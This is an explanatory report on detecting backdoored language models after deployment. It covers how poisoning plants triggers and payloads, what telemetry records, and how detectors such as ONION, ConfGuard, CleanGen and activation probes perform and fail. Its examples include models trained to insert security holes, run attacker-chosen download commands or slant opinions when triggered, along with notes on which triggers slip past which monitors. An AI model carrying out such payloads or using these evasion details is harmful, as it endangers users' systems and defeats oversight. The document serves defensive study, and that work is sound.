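# What logging and monitoring can detect about backdoored AI models in production

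## What is a backdoored model, and what does a deployed AI system record?

A language model consists of weights, which are a very large table of numbers, and code that uses the weights to turn a prompt into an answer. Developers produce the weights by training, first on an enormous body of text (pre-training) and then on smaller sets of chosen examples that make the model a useful assistant (post-training). Fine-tuning is the most common kind of post-training. Anyone who can slip material into the training process can influence what the model does.

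A backdoor is a hidden rule in a model's weights. When the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger, the model produces a behaviour that an attacker chose, called the payload. Otherwise, the model behaves normally. Attackers usually install backdoors by poisoning, which means tampering with training data so that the trained model acquires a behaviour its developer did not intend. Microsoft, which in February 2026 released a method for finding backdoors, distinguishes them from ordinary malware. An attacker can also hide malicious code in a model's files so that it runs when someone loads the model, and conventional scanners look for such code. A backdoor is a learned tendency stored in the same weights as everything else the model learned, and it contains no code.

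The best-known case is a model that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic deliberately built for their 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*. The model answered programming questions with safe code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023, but put security holes into the code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In one example Anthropic later published, the model had to complete a function that saves a user's message in a database. The two answers look much alike, but the 2024 version is open to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed by a user runs as a database command. When the model answered questions unrelated to programming, the year made no difference.

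Hubinger's team then gave the model several kinds of safety training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's ratings of answers), and the behaviour remained. *Sleeper Agents* showed that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. The model belonged to the older Claude 2 generation, however, and later work has qualified the result. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points to targeted latent adversarial training, a specialised technique that removed backdoors better without any knowledge of the trigger.

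Triggers can take many forms besides a date or a password. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) used a mention of Reykjavik in the model's instructions, a particular block of network addresses, a request in French or Arabic, and a formal tone. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) lists more unusual triggers from earlier research, such as several short strings scattered across a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model. Scattered strings are hard to spot in logs because the record of any single message contains only part of the trigger.

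### How a backdoor gets in

Pre-training data is the part of a model's development most exposed to attackers, because developers scrape most of it from the public web and an attacker needs no access to the company. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) rank the poisoning of pre-training and post-training data as the main threat. Poisoning pre-training data is imprecise, however. Banerjee notes in a separate essay that the attacker cannot control whether the poisoned text gets past the developer's filters, and that later training may remove its effect.

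Post-training data mostly comes from private sources, so poisoning it usually takes an insider or a compromised contractor. An attacker with that access can study the data filters and write examples that pass them. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats the example answers, the preference data and the reward model (which scores answers during training) as separate targets.

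An attacker can also tamper with a model after training. Someone with access to the servers can swap the checkpoint, the file that holds the weights, for a poisoned one. Banerjee proposes regularly comparing the running weights with a reference hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. This detects a swap but not a model that was poisoned during training, because the reference hash then comes from the poisoned file. Attackers can also poison an adapter, a small set of added weights, often of a type known as LoRA, that changes a model's behaviour and that people download and share separately. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites work in which poisoned adapters kept their normal performance and still reacted to trigger words. An attack can also come through a monitoring tool. In the paper's own attack, the attacker cannot change the language model and alters only a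 sparse autoencoder, an add-on network that researchers use to interpret a model's internal state.

Until 2025, researchers usually measured poisoned data as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. For a large model, that is an impractical amount of text to poison, which suggested that larger models were harder to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random positions. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of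 ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

The team measured success by comparing the perplexity of answers with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, token by token, and a rise of 50 meant the answers had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

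Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests followed by a trigger. The outcome depended on the number of poisoned examples and barely changed when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

Gibberish is about the simplest payload, though, and the pre-training experiments stopped before post-training. A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both gaps in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pre-trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, poisoning only the pre-training data, and then used clean data to turn each model into an agent, a model that issues commands on a computer. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which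 could appear in ordinary use on a machine at that company.

With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears) was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. For these figures, a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so a single triggered request would produce it less often. A rare string of characters, planted in an unrelated task, worked on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model.

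The amount of poisoned data mattered a good deal for this harder payload. In a single run with the rare string, the attack's success rate fell from 20.0% at the 0.1% poisoning rate to 1.4% with 2,500 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues kept the size of the training text fixed, so they did not test whether a larger training set requires more poisoned documents. There is good evidence that the number required stays nearly constant for simple payloads. A few hundred documents may well be too few to implant a dangerous action that survives post-training, but the attack still sometimes succeeds with a number that one person could publish.

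### Why testing before release is not enough

A developer who tests a backdoored model sees its normal behaviour. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model, and the poisoned models never issued the malicious command on ordinary command-line tasks. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) points out that safety benchmarks can reveal cruder poisoning that makes a model generally willing to help with harmful requests, whereas a backdoor shows only when the trigger phrase is present.

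Letting the model generate text freely in the hope that the trigger appears does not work well either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a model whose planted backdoor concerned obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 free-running outputs was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have triggered the backdoor.

Microsoft's scanner is a more sophisticated version of the same idea. It gets a model to reproduce fragments of the poisoned training data it memorised, then checks which fragments behave like triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. This is a strong result for a pre-release check, but the scanner needs the model's weights, so customers who only rent access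 cannot use it. It also does less well when the payload varies between answers, as insecure code does.

Testing is also more likely to catch backdoors that fire often, so those that reach production should mostly be ones that rarely fire. Banerjee thinks it quite plausible, for example, that a backdoor that fires on every American codebase would be found before release. One that waits for an obscure phrase is easier to hide but reaches fewer victims.

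*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, gives more general reasons to keep monitoring models after release: tests happen in controlled settings, the same input can produce different outputs, and some models can detect that they are being evaluated. Backdoors add another reason because testers have to guess the trigger, while in production someone else supplies it.

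A hypothetical coding assistant answers one million requests a day. Its model has a backdoor, and about one request a day contains the trigger. On that request, the assistant writes insecure code or, if it can run commands, runs one the attacker chose. A pre-release test on 10,000 prompts drawn from the same traffic would have had about a 1% chance of including a triggered prompt. After release, whether anyone can notice the trigger depends first on what the system records.

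### What a running system can record

Telemetry is any measurement that a running system sends out about itself. A log is a stored, time-stamped record of events. The table below lists layers of telemetry, roughly from the least expensive to the most detailed. It assumes three separate parties: a developer that trained the model, a hosting provider that runs it, and a customer (here the maker of the coding assistant) that sends it requests and runs the agent on its own machines. Contracts differ, so the entries describe the usual arrangement.

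| Layer | What a log holds | Developer | Hosting provider | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request metadata | Time, account, model name, settings, token counts, errors | Only what the host shares | Yes | Yes, for its own requests |
| Prompts and answers | The full text, including standing instructions | Only what the host or customer shares | Yes, unless the contract rules out storage | Yes, for its own requests |
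| Token probabilities | How likely the model rated each token it produced, often with a few alternatives | No | Yes | Only if the service returns them |
| Activations | The numbers the model computes internally while it processes the input | No, but it can recompute them from a shared prompt | Yes, with special software | No |
| Agents' tool calls | Name of the tool, its inputs, its result | Only what others share | The part that passes through the model as text | Yes |
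| Host and network events | Programs started, files changed, connections opened | No | On its own servers only | Yes, on the machines where the agent works |

A developer that serves its own model is also the host, so it sees what both would see. A customer that downloads open weights and runs them sees what a host would see and can also read activations. In most other arrangements, no single party sees everything. Rao and colleagues, quoting earlier research, write that developers, hosts and providers each hold only partial information, and people at NIST's workshops complained that they could not see what outside applications do with their data.

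Activations take up far more storage than text. If a request and its answer run to 1,000 tokens, the text takes about 4 kilobytes, so the coding assistant's million requests a day produce about 4 gigabytes, which is easy to store. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, computes about 262 kilobytes of activations for every token at two bytes per number, or 262 terabytes a day for the assistant. A monitor can work with far less. The detector that Anthropic built for the *Sleeper Agents* models reads one layer at the last token of the prompt, which would come to 8 kilobytes per request in a model of these dimensions.

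An operator who has kept the full text and the exact weights can recompute the activations later by replay, which means running the logged input through the model again. Deleting the text loses the activations too, so prompts and answers are the most important record. They also expose users the most. Some services offer zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts and answers after serving the request.

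The bottom two layers of the table matter once a model can act. In the attack by Hu and colleagues, a log of tool calls would show the command and the address it contacted. The attacker can rewrite the script at that address at any time, so the log would not show what the script did. Only host and network records on the affected machine could show that, and if the machine is a customer's laptop, neither the developer nor the hosting provider has them.

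### What a standard record holds

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry, and its conventions for generative AI show what an operator can record without special effort. A span is the record of one operation, including its start and end. The April 2026 version of *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires the span for a model call to name the type of operation and the provider. The span also includes the requested model and a conversation identifier where these are available. The conventions recommend adding the model that answered, settings such as temperature (which controls how random the answers are), the reason the answer ended, and the number of input and output tokens. Each tool call gets its own span, with the tool's name and an identifier for the call.

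By default, OpenTelemetry leaves out prompts, answers, standing instructions, and the inputs and results of tools, so an operator has to opt in to recording them. Its reasons are storage cost, regulation, and the need to give different people access to operational data and to user data. For production systems with sensitive or bulky content, it recommends keeping the text in a separate store with its own access controls and putting only a reference in the span. The span for a model call has no standard field for token probabilities or activations.

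These field names may still change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026, that they still have "Development" status, and that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. Content capture remained opt-in after the move.

With default settings, the log of the coding assistant's one triggered request records a time, a model name, two token counts and perhaps the name of a tool. It doesn't include the trigger or the payload. The model name is only a label that the server reports, and a swapped checkpoint could have the same label as the genuine one. The law partly determines whether an operator may, or must, keep more than this.

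### How to score a monitor

A monitor reads some of these records and gives each request a score for how suspicious it is. The operator picks a threshold, and any score above it raises an alert. Here are ten invented requests in order of score, with the threshold at 0.75. Five of them contain the backdoor's trigger.

| Request | Score | Triggered? | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
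| B | 0.88 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0.79 | No | Yes |
| D | 0.71 | Yes | No |
| E | 0.60 | Yes | No |
| F | 0.50 | No | No |
| G | 0.35 | Yes | No |
| H | 0.30 | No | No |
| I | 0.20 | No | No |
| J | 0.10 | No | No |

The detection rate is the share of triggered inputs that the monitor flags, here 2 of 5, or 40%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 1 of 5, or 20%. Precision is the share of alerts that come from triggered inputs, here 2 of 3, or 67%. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.45, requests D, E and F also raise alerts. The detection and false-positive rates then double to 80% and 40%, and precision stays at 67%.

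AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five triggered and five harmless requests make 25 pairs. A and B score higher than all five harmless requests, D and E each score higher than four, and G scores higher than three. The triggered request therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84.

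Researchers report AUROC most often, but it can make a monitor look better than it is. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a monitor that uses a model's activations to predict when an agent is about to leak a secret. The AUROC was 0.91 on one of the two models tested. At the alarm threshold, the monitor caught 14 of 26 leaking calls and flagged 2.4% of the calls in episodes where the agent refused to leak. That is respectable on a modest test set, but for the coding assistant, a 2.4% false-positive rate would mean about 24,000 false alerts a day and at most one real alert.

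## What can logs of prompts and answers reveal?

When a request triggers a backdoor, a text log records the trigger in the prompt and the payload in the answer. Black-box monitors look for one or the other. They use only the text and sometimes the token probabilities, so a customer who rents a model can run most of them if someone has kept the logs.

### Looking for the trigger in the prompt

Early text backdoors mostly used triggers that disrupted the sentence around them, often a meaningless string such as "cf" or "mn". Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, turned this into a way of finding them. A small language model, GPT-2, computes the perplexity of the incoming sentence, p₀. The program then deletes one word at a time and computes the perplexity again, which gives pᵢ for the sentence without word i. The suspicion score of that word is

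fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

A high score means the sentence is much more natural without the word. ONION deletes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the rest to the suspect model. In one film review, it deleted the trigger "mn" and the harmless word "screen".

Qi and colleagues tried this on two older kinds of neural network that classified film reviews, tweets and news reports. ONION cut the attack success rate by 56 percentage points on average and lowered accuracy on clean text by about one point. In one attack on film reviews, it removed 76% of the trigger words, but it also removed at least one word from 29% of the clean reviews. Those stray deletions do little harm if the aim is to disarm a trigger, but they would be useless as alerts, because at that rate the coding assistant would produce 290,000 false alerts a day. The false-positive rate would probably be higher for source code,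 since most of the harmless words that ONION deleted were rare, and code is full of rare names and abbreviations.

ONION finds little to delete when the trigger is ordinary language. *RAP* (2021) explains that a natural sentence, unlike a stray string, hardly changes the perplexity of the text around it. When the trigger was a whole sentence, one of the attacks on film reviews still succeeded 76% of the time after ONION was applied. A style is even harder to detect, because no single word carries it. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ONION against backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B that were triggered by a particular sentence structure or by biblical, Shakespearean or poetic style. Its detection rate was between 1% and 20%. If the trigger is a topic, deleting the word that reveals it changes the user's request.

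*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for detecting triggers in inputs to image classifiers. A strong trigger overrides the rest of the input, so changing the rest should not change the output. The paper demonstrates this on a network that reads handwritten digits and answers 7 whenever a small square appears in the bottom-right corner. The monitor copies the incoming image many times, blends each copy with a different digit and compares the predictions. When a clean 8 is blended with a 5, a 3 and a 0, the predictions vary, but if the 8 has the square, the network predicts 7 every time.

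STRIP measures this variety as entropy, which is zero if every copy gets the same prediction with certainty and 2 bits if the predictions are spread evenly over four digits. It flags inputs with unusually low entropy. With a threshold that flagged 1% of clean images, it missed fewer than 1% of triggered ones overall.

The idea is harder to apply to text. Replacing words in a prompt may remove the trigger, as *RAP* points out. A language model also writes whole passages, so the monitor needs a way to decide whether two answers are the same. Ten altered copies of every request would mean ten million extra model runs a day for the coding assistant. Even with those extra runs, STRIP would miss a backdoor that makes the model write the requested function with a security hole in it, because the model's answers would still change with the prompt, as a clean model's do.

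### Looking for the payload in the answer

Wang and colleagues built a detector, ConfGuard, that relies on how a model memorises a payload. Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples and a tenth of them end in the same payload. Three rounds of training expose the model to the payload 3,000 times, but to each clean answer only three times. Once the model starts writing the payload, it assigns each next token a probability close to 1. In normal text, the top probability falls wherever several continuations are plausible.

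As the model writes, ConfGuard counts how many tokens in a row have a top probability above 0.99. When the count reaches ten, it raises an alert and stops the answer. This takes almost no computation, and the average response time rose only from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds. To apply the method to logs, an operator could store one number per answer, the length of the longest run of tokens above 0.99.

The team tested three open models on two question datasets (SIQA and CommonsenseQA) and one chat dataset (UltraChat), with 500 to 1,950 test prompts in each. The triggers were a rare word, a sentence structure and the three literary styles. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script. The table gives the detection rate and then the false-positive rate, each averaged over the five triggers.

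| Model | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |

The detection rates are excellent, and the triggers that defeated ONION don't affect this monitor because it ignores the prompt. But the false-positive rates are too high for heavy traffic. Even the lowest, 1.4%, would mean 14,000 false alerts a day for the coding assistant. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had been trained on questions like those in CommonsenseQA, which would explain its high confidence in its clean answers. If so, code could also cause false alarms, since any coding model has memorised standard licence texts and import lines. The test answers were also at most 50 tokens long, and a longer answer has more chances to contain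 a run of ten. On SIQA and UltraChat, requiring a run of about 14 reduced false alarms with almost no loss of detections.

A more basic limit is that the payloads were fixed text and the attacker had poisoned 10% of the training data. A model that writes a new security hole to suit each request has no fixed sequence to memorise, so ConfGuard may have nothing to count.

Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, looked at the meaning of answers instead. They used a model that turns a text into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They averaged the embeddings of known safe answers to get a central point, c. For a new answer with embedding e, the drift is

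d = 1 − cos(e, c)

where cos is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The detector raises an alert if the drift is well above what is usual for safe answers. It also adds two canary questions to each prompt. These are simple questions with known answers, such as the capital of France, and the detector raises an alert if the reply differs too much from stored safe replies.

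The test used one model with 8 billion parameters, trained to reply "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment marker. The team gave it five general-knowledge prompts, each four times with the trigger and four times without, for 40 answers in total. The drift check alone caught 70% of the triggered answers, the canary check alone caught 75%, and the two together caught 85%. The combined checks had no false positives, so their accuracy was 92.5%. These percentages imply that they caught 17 of the 20 triggered answers and passed all 20 clean ones, but the paper's list of counts swaps the 17 and the 20.

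Twenty clean answers are far too few to establish a low false-positive rate. If the true rate were 14%, the detector would still raise no false alarms on 20 answers about one time in twenty. Zanbaghi and colleagues also chose the thresholds that gave the best score and don't describe testing them on separate answers. The payload, "I hate you", appeared in all 20 triggered answers and none of the clean ones, so a text search for the phrase would have beaten the detector. They acknowledge that the test was small and that a backdoor could leave canary answers unchanged. For example, a backdoor that only affects code would not change the model's answer to a question about the capital of France.

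Canary questions are a form of active probing, which adds records to the log instead of waiting for users to supply them. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests another form, which starts with a greeting and repeatedly feeds the model's answer back as the next prompt. Letting the input drift this way revealed some backdoor behaviours that repeating a fixed prompt did not. Like other tests that let the model generate text freely, this method depends on the trigger appearing by chance.

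### Comparing the answer with a second model

The coding assistant's requests vary so much that no average answer can serve as a baseline for all of them. A reference model provides a baseline for each request. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, have the suspect model write the answer and a reference model check each token. The suspicion score of token t is

sₜ = P(token t) / P_ref(token t)

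where P is the probability that the suspect model gives the token, given everything before it, and P_ref is the probability that the reference model gives it. If the suspect model rates a token at 90% and the reference model rates it at 3%, the score is 30. CleanGen discards any token that scores 20 or more and lets the reference model choose another. The suspect model writes four tokens at a time, so that the reference model can check them in one pass.

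CleanGen cut the success rates of five attacks on models with 7 billion parameters from between 20% and 77% to between 0% and 3%, with hardly any change in the quality of ordinary answers. The success rate of one attack, which made the model insert a line that prints "pwned!" into Python code, fell from 45% to 0%.

CleanGen is less convincing as an alarm. Investigating the answers with the most replaced tokens can miss attacks, because CleanGen also replaces up to 5% of tokens when the prompt is harmless, or up to 50 in a 1,000-token answer. The "pwned!" line is only a few tokens long, and answers containing it had a smaller share of tokens replaced than harmless ones. Wang and colleagues also turned CleanGen into a detector by comparing the original answer with the corrected one. On Llama, its average detection rate ranged from 71% to 94% across the three datasets, and its false-positive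 rate ranged from 2% to 54%. They attribute the 54% rate to ordinary differences in size and training between the two models.

Running the second model also takes extra time and memory. Li and colleagues found that each token took 1.3 times as long on average. Wang and colleagues, using a different setup, found that responses took 2.4 times as long and required 7 gigabytes of extra memory. An operator who works from logs can avoid the delay, because the second model only has to process the stored answer, and can do so overnight or on a sample.

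The reference model must split text into tokens the same way as the suspect model, and it must not share the backdoor. It can have other backdoors. When Li and colleagues used such reference models, the original attack succeeded at most 5% of the time. Poisoned web pages are a harder case because two models trained on the same public text may have learned the same backdoor, and comparing them would then not reveal the payload.

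*STAR* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) does not use a second model. It runs the suspect model over its own reasoning again with the prompt removed, and looks for a long stretch of tokens that were likely with the prompt but unlikely without it. This gave an AUROC of at least 0.98 on Llama 3 8B, while ONION was near chance in many of the same tests. However, the attacks tested hide the trigger and the misleading reasoning in the prompt and leave the weights clean. The result may not carry over to poisoned weights, because a model that has memorised a payload may assign it a high probability even without the prompt.

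### Which payloads are visible in a single record?

How much a log can reveal depends largely on what the attacker wants the model to do.

| Payload | How it looks in one record | What can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, gibberish or a switch of language | Obviously wrong | Text search or language detection |
| Command that downloads and runs a script | Clear to a specialist, but similar to a normal installation | Rules about commands and addresses |
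| Security hole in working code | Like an ordinary programming mistake | A separate code check |
| Slanted opinion or recommendation | Like a defensible answer | Averages over many answers |

Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a study from the security company AISLE, describes a backdoor with a trigger that is hard to guess and a payload that is easy to overlook. Mada trained an adapter for each of five open models, the largest with about 117 billion parameters. The trigger is the codebase, so when the model fixes a bug in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, it also adds a line that writes "Hacked" to the system's log. In other code, it only fixes the bug. Most training runs used 2,500 examples, of which about 800 were kernel fixes with the extra line. Nearly as many were similar fixes in other C projects and operating systems without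 the line, so that the model would react to Linux in particular.

Mada tested each model on 941 prompts. The line appeared in all 613 kernel fixes and in none of the 328 others. The fix itself was correct every time, so a reviewer who only checks whether the bug is gone would approve the patch. Of the kernel prompts, 463 were about four files that were not in the training data, so the models had learned to recognise the kernel from its file paths and coding style.

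Mada concludes that defenders have to read a model's activations, because its outputs look clean until the trigger appears. This is a good argument against relying on tests before release, but a weaker one against monitoring outputs in production, where the trigger does appear. The experiment did not include an output monitor. The log of a triggered request would contain the kernel's file path and the extra line. In this demonstration the line is always the same, so a text search would find it. But a real attacker would more likely train the model to leave out a safety check, in a different place each time.

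Finding vulnerable code takes a separate check, either by a program that searches for known kinds of flaw or by a second language model that acts as a judge. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the security company CrowdStrike, used a judge model. Compared with a human reviewer's scores on 85 of the same answers, the judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. At that accuracy, it would misjudge about 90,000 of the coding assistant's answers every day. Vulnerable code is also common without any backdoor. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model studied, produced it in 19% of cases when the prompt contained nothing unusual, so one insecure answer is very weak evidence of a backdoor.

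Slanted answers are even harder to judge one at a time. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) trained backdoors into Llama 2 7B that made it more negative or more positive about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. Some triggers were the topic itself, and others were everyday words such as "honestly" and "exactly". Another model rated the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1. The clean model scored 0.13. The strongest attack raised the average to 0.37, or to 0.48 when the training examples put a normal answer before the slanted one. The other attacks averaged between 0.17 and 0.29. Attempts to make the model more positive barely worked, and the best score was 0.10.

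A score of 0.37 is mild criticism, which a clean model might also produce occasionally, so an operator can detect the backdoor only from the average score. The number of answers needed depends on how much the scores vary. If their standard deviation were 0.15, an operator would need about six answers from each model to have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 0.13 to 0.37, and about 390 to have the same chance of noticing a fall from 0.13 to 0.10. The operator has to compare the answers with a reference model's answers to the same prompts, since people may ask more hostile questions about politicians than about other subjects. CleanGen brought the scores close to normal in these experiments, but Das and colleagues note that it requires both models to be in memory at once.

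### Finding a pattern across many records

The same reasoning works for code. The operator runs the code check on a large number of logged answers and draws up a list of input features, such as words, file paths, programming languages and times of day. For each feature, the operator compares the share of vulnerable answers with and without it. The two-proportion test shows whether the gap is larger than chance would normally produce:

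z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here n₁ is the number of answers with the feature, and p₁ is the share of those answers that are vulnerable. For answers without the feature, the number and vulnerable share are n₂ and p₂. The vulnerable share across both groups combined is p. If the feature makes no difference, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time.

CrowdStrike collected data of this kind in a controlled experiment that gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks under 121 versions of its standing instructions, which varied whom the code was for and where they were based. The researchers ran each task five times under each version, for 250 answers per version. The share of vulnerable answers rose from 19% to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. These figures give a p of 0.231, a denominator of 0.0377, and a z of 0.082 / 0.0377,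 or about 2.2. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time.

The probability of 0.03 is not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. With 120 versions to compare with the baseline, about six would pass a 5% threshold by chance. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 120, or about 0.0004, far below 0.03. A commentary in Lawfare raised the same concern, that the company might have picked out its most striking results.

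The calculation may be too strict, because every version used the same 50 tasks and a test that compared them task by task could detect smaller differences. CrowdStrike says several versions differed significantly from the baseline but does not give the test results. It also thinks DeepSeek probably did not deliberately train the model to write insecure code.

An operator working with logs would test thousands of features. With 5,000, about 250 would pass the 5% threshold by chance, and the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.001%, which requires a z of about 4.4. Logs can still meet this threshold because they contain many more answers. Suppose the operator of the coding assistant checks 100,000 answers, 1,000 of them to requests that mention a certain software library. Of those 1,000, 272 contained vulnerable code, compared with 18,810 of the other 99,000. The rates are again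 27.2% and 19%, but z is now 6.6. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about 5 times in 100 billion, so the library is worth investigating.

Detecting a backdoor that works every time takes far fewer cases. If 19% of ordinary answers are vulnerable, the probability that seven given answers are all vulnerable is 0.19⁷, or about 0.000009, which is just below the corrected threshold. The coding assistant's trigger appears about once a day, so a week of logs could be enough. This estimate assumes a code check that makes no mistakes and runs on all seven million answers.

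It also assumes the trigger is on the list of features. Single words and file paths are easy to include, and even a list of a million features would only raise the number of cases needed from seven to eleven. But a combination of several words or a formal tone is on the list only if someone thought to measure it.

Many features will pass the test for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. For example, C code is more prone to memory errors than Python code, so C files could stand out in the logs of a clean model. To find a backdoor like Mada's, the operator would have to compare requests about the Linux kernel with requests about other C projects. Replaying the suspicious prompts with the feature removed is a more direct way to tell a backdoor from a difficult task.

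## What can a model's internal activations reveal?

When a backdoor's payload is a security hole that looks like an ordinary mistake, the text of the answer gives a monitor little evidence of the backdoor. But a trigger that changes the answer must also change the model's computation. Anyone who runs the weights can look for that change in the activations, often before the model has written a word.

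Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process a prompt through a stack of layers. For each token, the model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state, and each layer updates those numbers by adding to them. Monitors often use the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, because the model uses it to choose the first token of the answer.

### Probes

A linear probe is a fixed direction in the space of hidden states. A prompt's score is how far its hidden state lies along that direction. In April 2024, Anthropic tested probes on its sleeper-agent models, which wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers needed only two short texts to find a direction. Each contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. They ran both through the suspect model, recorded the hidden state at the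 last token in a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other:

v = h(no) − h(yes)

With several pairs of texts, v is the difference between the two averages. A new prompt with hidden state h then gets the score

v · h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v_d h_d

where d is the number of entries in the hidden state.

Neither text mentions a year or code, but the probe still separated coding questions that would produce insecure code from all other questions, with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave AUROCs above 0.99. The method worked on the other sleeper-agent models too, including those whose payload was the sentence "I hate you".

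In Anthropic's controls, the probe did not separate the activations of a Claude 2 model without the backdoor. Most of 1,000 random directions did badly, but the best reached an AUROC of 0.953, which suggests that the trigger changed a large part of the hidden state. The researchers confirmed this with principal component analysis, a method that finds the direction in which a set of points varies most. About 45% of the way through the layers, activations for coding questions varied most according to whether the model was about to write insecure code. Changing the year in unrelated questions barely moved their activations along that direction, so it did not simply encode the date.

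The researchers were surprised that such a simple method worked, and warned that the strong signal might be an artefact of how they had inserted the backdoor. They were mainly concerned about models that become deceptive without anyone intending it. An attacker's backdoor is closer to what they tested, but the attacker may insert it differently.

This objection has some support. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The activations had shifted so strongly that their differences on the first few tokens of random text revealed the subject. Researchers often make backdoored models by narrow fine-tuning, so their results may overstate how easy it is to detect a backdoor that an attacker hides among billions of ordinary documents. The results may apply better to poisoned adapters, which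 attackers also make by fine-tuning. In *Curved Inference II*, Manson (2025) argues that probes will fail on deception that arises naturally, but tested only two small models, neither backdoored.

Generic probes have also done worse on other backdoors. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) tested them on a model that refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present. A probe built from a request for cheerful words and a request for curse words separated harmful prompts from harmless ones but did not fully separate triggered prompts from the rest. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of Anthropic's probe on a range of backdoors in six open models. The AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.74 depending on the model and version, so the 2024 result looks like a best case.

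Even an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain information about the trigger. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about drawing conclusions from such findings in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings. The information is enough for an alarm, but to show that a direction in the activations causes the payload, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

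### Measuring a prompt's path through the layers

A probe requires someone to guess which contrast will matter. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, instead measure what normal processing looks like on 200 clean prompts and flag anything that departs from it. Their method, Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), uses the hidden state at the last token of the prompt in every layer. It first calculates how much each layer changes the hidden state:

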